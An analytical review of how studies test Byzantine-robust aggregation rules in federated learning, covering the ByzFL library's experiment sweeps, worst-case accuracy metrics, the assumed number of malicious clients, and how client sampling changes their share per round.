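*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for testing robust rules. The user lists the numbers of malicious clients, levels of heterogeneity, rules and attacks in one file, and the program runs every combination. The sample file has 10 benign clients and adds one, two, three or four malicious ones.

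The number of benign clients stays the same, and so does the amount of benign data, so a drop in accuracy can't come from losing benign data. But four malicious clients out of 14 make up only 29 percent. With 10 benign clients, the median tolerates nine malicious ones and Krum seven. A user can easily add these numbers to the list, but the number of training runs grows quickly. The sample file has four numbers of malicious clients, three levels of heterogeneity, two rules, two attacks and three repetitions, which makes 144 runs. Testing every number up to nine malicious clients would take 324.

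For each number of malicious clients and level of heterogeneity, the program finds the highest test accuracy the model reached under each attack, then reports the lowest of these values. This worst case measures robustness better than the averages in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose one rule keeps 90 percent accuracy under seven attacks but falls to 10 percent under an eighth, while another keeps 75 percent under all eight. The first has the higher average, 80 percent, but an attacker would use the eighth attack.

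Taking the highest accuracy from any round, as in the studies by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, has the opposite effect because it hides a late collapse. The result also depends on which attacks the user lists, and the sample file lists only sign flipping and the small shift. In one example with very heterogeneous data and two malicious clients, the trimmed mean did well against an optimised version of the small shift but badly against two other attacks, so testing only the first attack would have made it look safe.

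The optimised attacks matter for any sweep over the number of malicious clients. In the library's standard version of the small shift, the user fixes the size, so extra malicious clients add weight but do not make the shift larger. The optimised version tries a range of sizes and picks the one that moves the server's result furthest from the benign mean. Its strength can therefore grow with the number of malicious clients, as a real attacker's would.

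### Does the server know how many clients are malicious?

A short code example by González and colleagues shows the usual arrangement, in which the attack and the trimmed mean are given the same number of malicious clients, here one. Three benign clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and the malicious client sends their mean with the sign reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The server removes the lowest and highest values in each coordinate and returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), compared with a benign mean of (4, 5, 6).

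If a second malicious client sent the same vector and the server still removed only one value from each end, the first coordinate would drop to 0.33, instead of the 1 it would be if the server correctly removed two. Users can test this kind of mismatch in ByzFL because its code sets the attack's number of malicious vectors separately, but the published examples don't test it.

Both Fang et al. and Cao and Gong also told the server the true number of malicious clients. This is reasonable for measuring how well a rule can do, but it favours rules that use the number over those that don't, such as the median. An operator would have to guess the number, and guessing too low can be nearly as bad as having no defence.

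Zhang and colleagues list Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and bucketing as the defences that require a known bound on the number of malicious clients. The list should also include DnC, which by their own description removes a multiple of the number of malicious clients, and the trimmed mean, which needs a fraction to trim. Their paper leaves the values used for each defence to the accompanying code.

### A fixed share or each rule's own maximum

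Testing every rule with the same share of malicious clients helps an operator choose a rule for that share, for example when an attacker controls 10 of 50 clients. The result holds only for that share and the attacks tested. It doesn't show how a rule performs against the larger numbers of malicious clients that its guarantee also covers. For the median, the guarantee extends to 24 of 50 clients, 14 more than in this example.

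In the Cronus study, Chang and colleagues tested each rule against the maximum number of malicious clients it is meant to tolerate. This tests whether a rule works at its stated limit, but it does not show which rule is better, because the rules face different numbers of attackers. The median and Bulyan, for example, rank differently when both face the same share of malicious clients. The table compares the Cronus results with those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who set that share at 20 percent for both rules. For each study, it gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under any listed attack. The figures from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cover only attackers who could not see the benign updates.

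| Dataset | Own maximum: median | Own maximum: Bulyan | 20 percent: median | 20 percent: Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Purchase | 80.5 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0 | 13.4 | 39.5 | 41.1 |

Bulyan did better than the median on all three datasets when each defense faced the maximum number of malicious clients it tolerates. With 20 percent malicious clients, the median did better on all three, though the difference on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much.

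Both studies tested Bulyan with nearly the same share of malicious clients, 20 to 22 percent, because its maximum is so low. Its losses rose in the second study mainly because of stronger attacks and different networks and training. The median faced these stronger attacks too, but its share of malicious clients fell from 48 or 49 percent to 20, and it lost less. Because the two studies differ in more than the malicious share, measuring how much of the reversal comes from the share alone would take a single study with the same attacks and networks.

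An operator who expects 20 percent malicious clients and reads only the Cronus results would choose Bulyan, which on Purchase could lose 16 points more than the median. Neither study supports choosing Bulyan if the operator expects 40 percent, because both tested it with only about half that share.

### Sweeps, and numbers that change between rounds

A sweep over the share of malicious clients can show where a rule starts to fail and where one rule overtakes another. It can also distinguish Krum, which collapsed on CIFAR-10 with 5 percent malicious clients, from rules whose losses grow gradually. A test at a single share would miss this. But the sweep has to extend to the highest limit among the rules and include points just below each rule's limit. Zhang and colleagues tested 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients, which leaves a gap between 20 and 48 percent, so their results can't show where in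 that range Krum or FLAME failed.

All these designs assume that the server receives the same number of malicious updates in every round, but that number can change if the server samples clients. The sample file for ByzFL has the server select 60 percent of clients per round. With 10 benign and four malicious clients, 29 percent of the clients are malicious, and the server would select about eight of the 14. If it draws at random from all 14, the sample includes all four malicious clients in 7 percent of rounds, and they then make up half of it. If the server samples only the benign clients and the malicious ones always take part, the malicious clients make up 40 percent of the participants in every round.

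A test that samples clients each round is closest to how a cross-device system works, but its result is harder to interpret. The model may fail because the aggregation rule is weak at the average share of malicious clients or because a few rounds exceeded the rule's limit. It may also survive only because the attacker did not exploit those rounds. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record the number of malicious clients in each round and include an attacker who waits for rounds with a malicious majority.

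*BackFed* recommends a large pool of clients with a low selection threshold to reduce the influence of malicious updates. If this means selecting a small fraction of the clients, it works well in a test where 1 percent are malicious, because those clients will rarely be in the sample. In a test with 40 percent, close to the tolerated maximum, a small sample makes things worse because malicious clients will sometimes outnumber benign ones in it.
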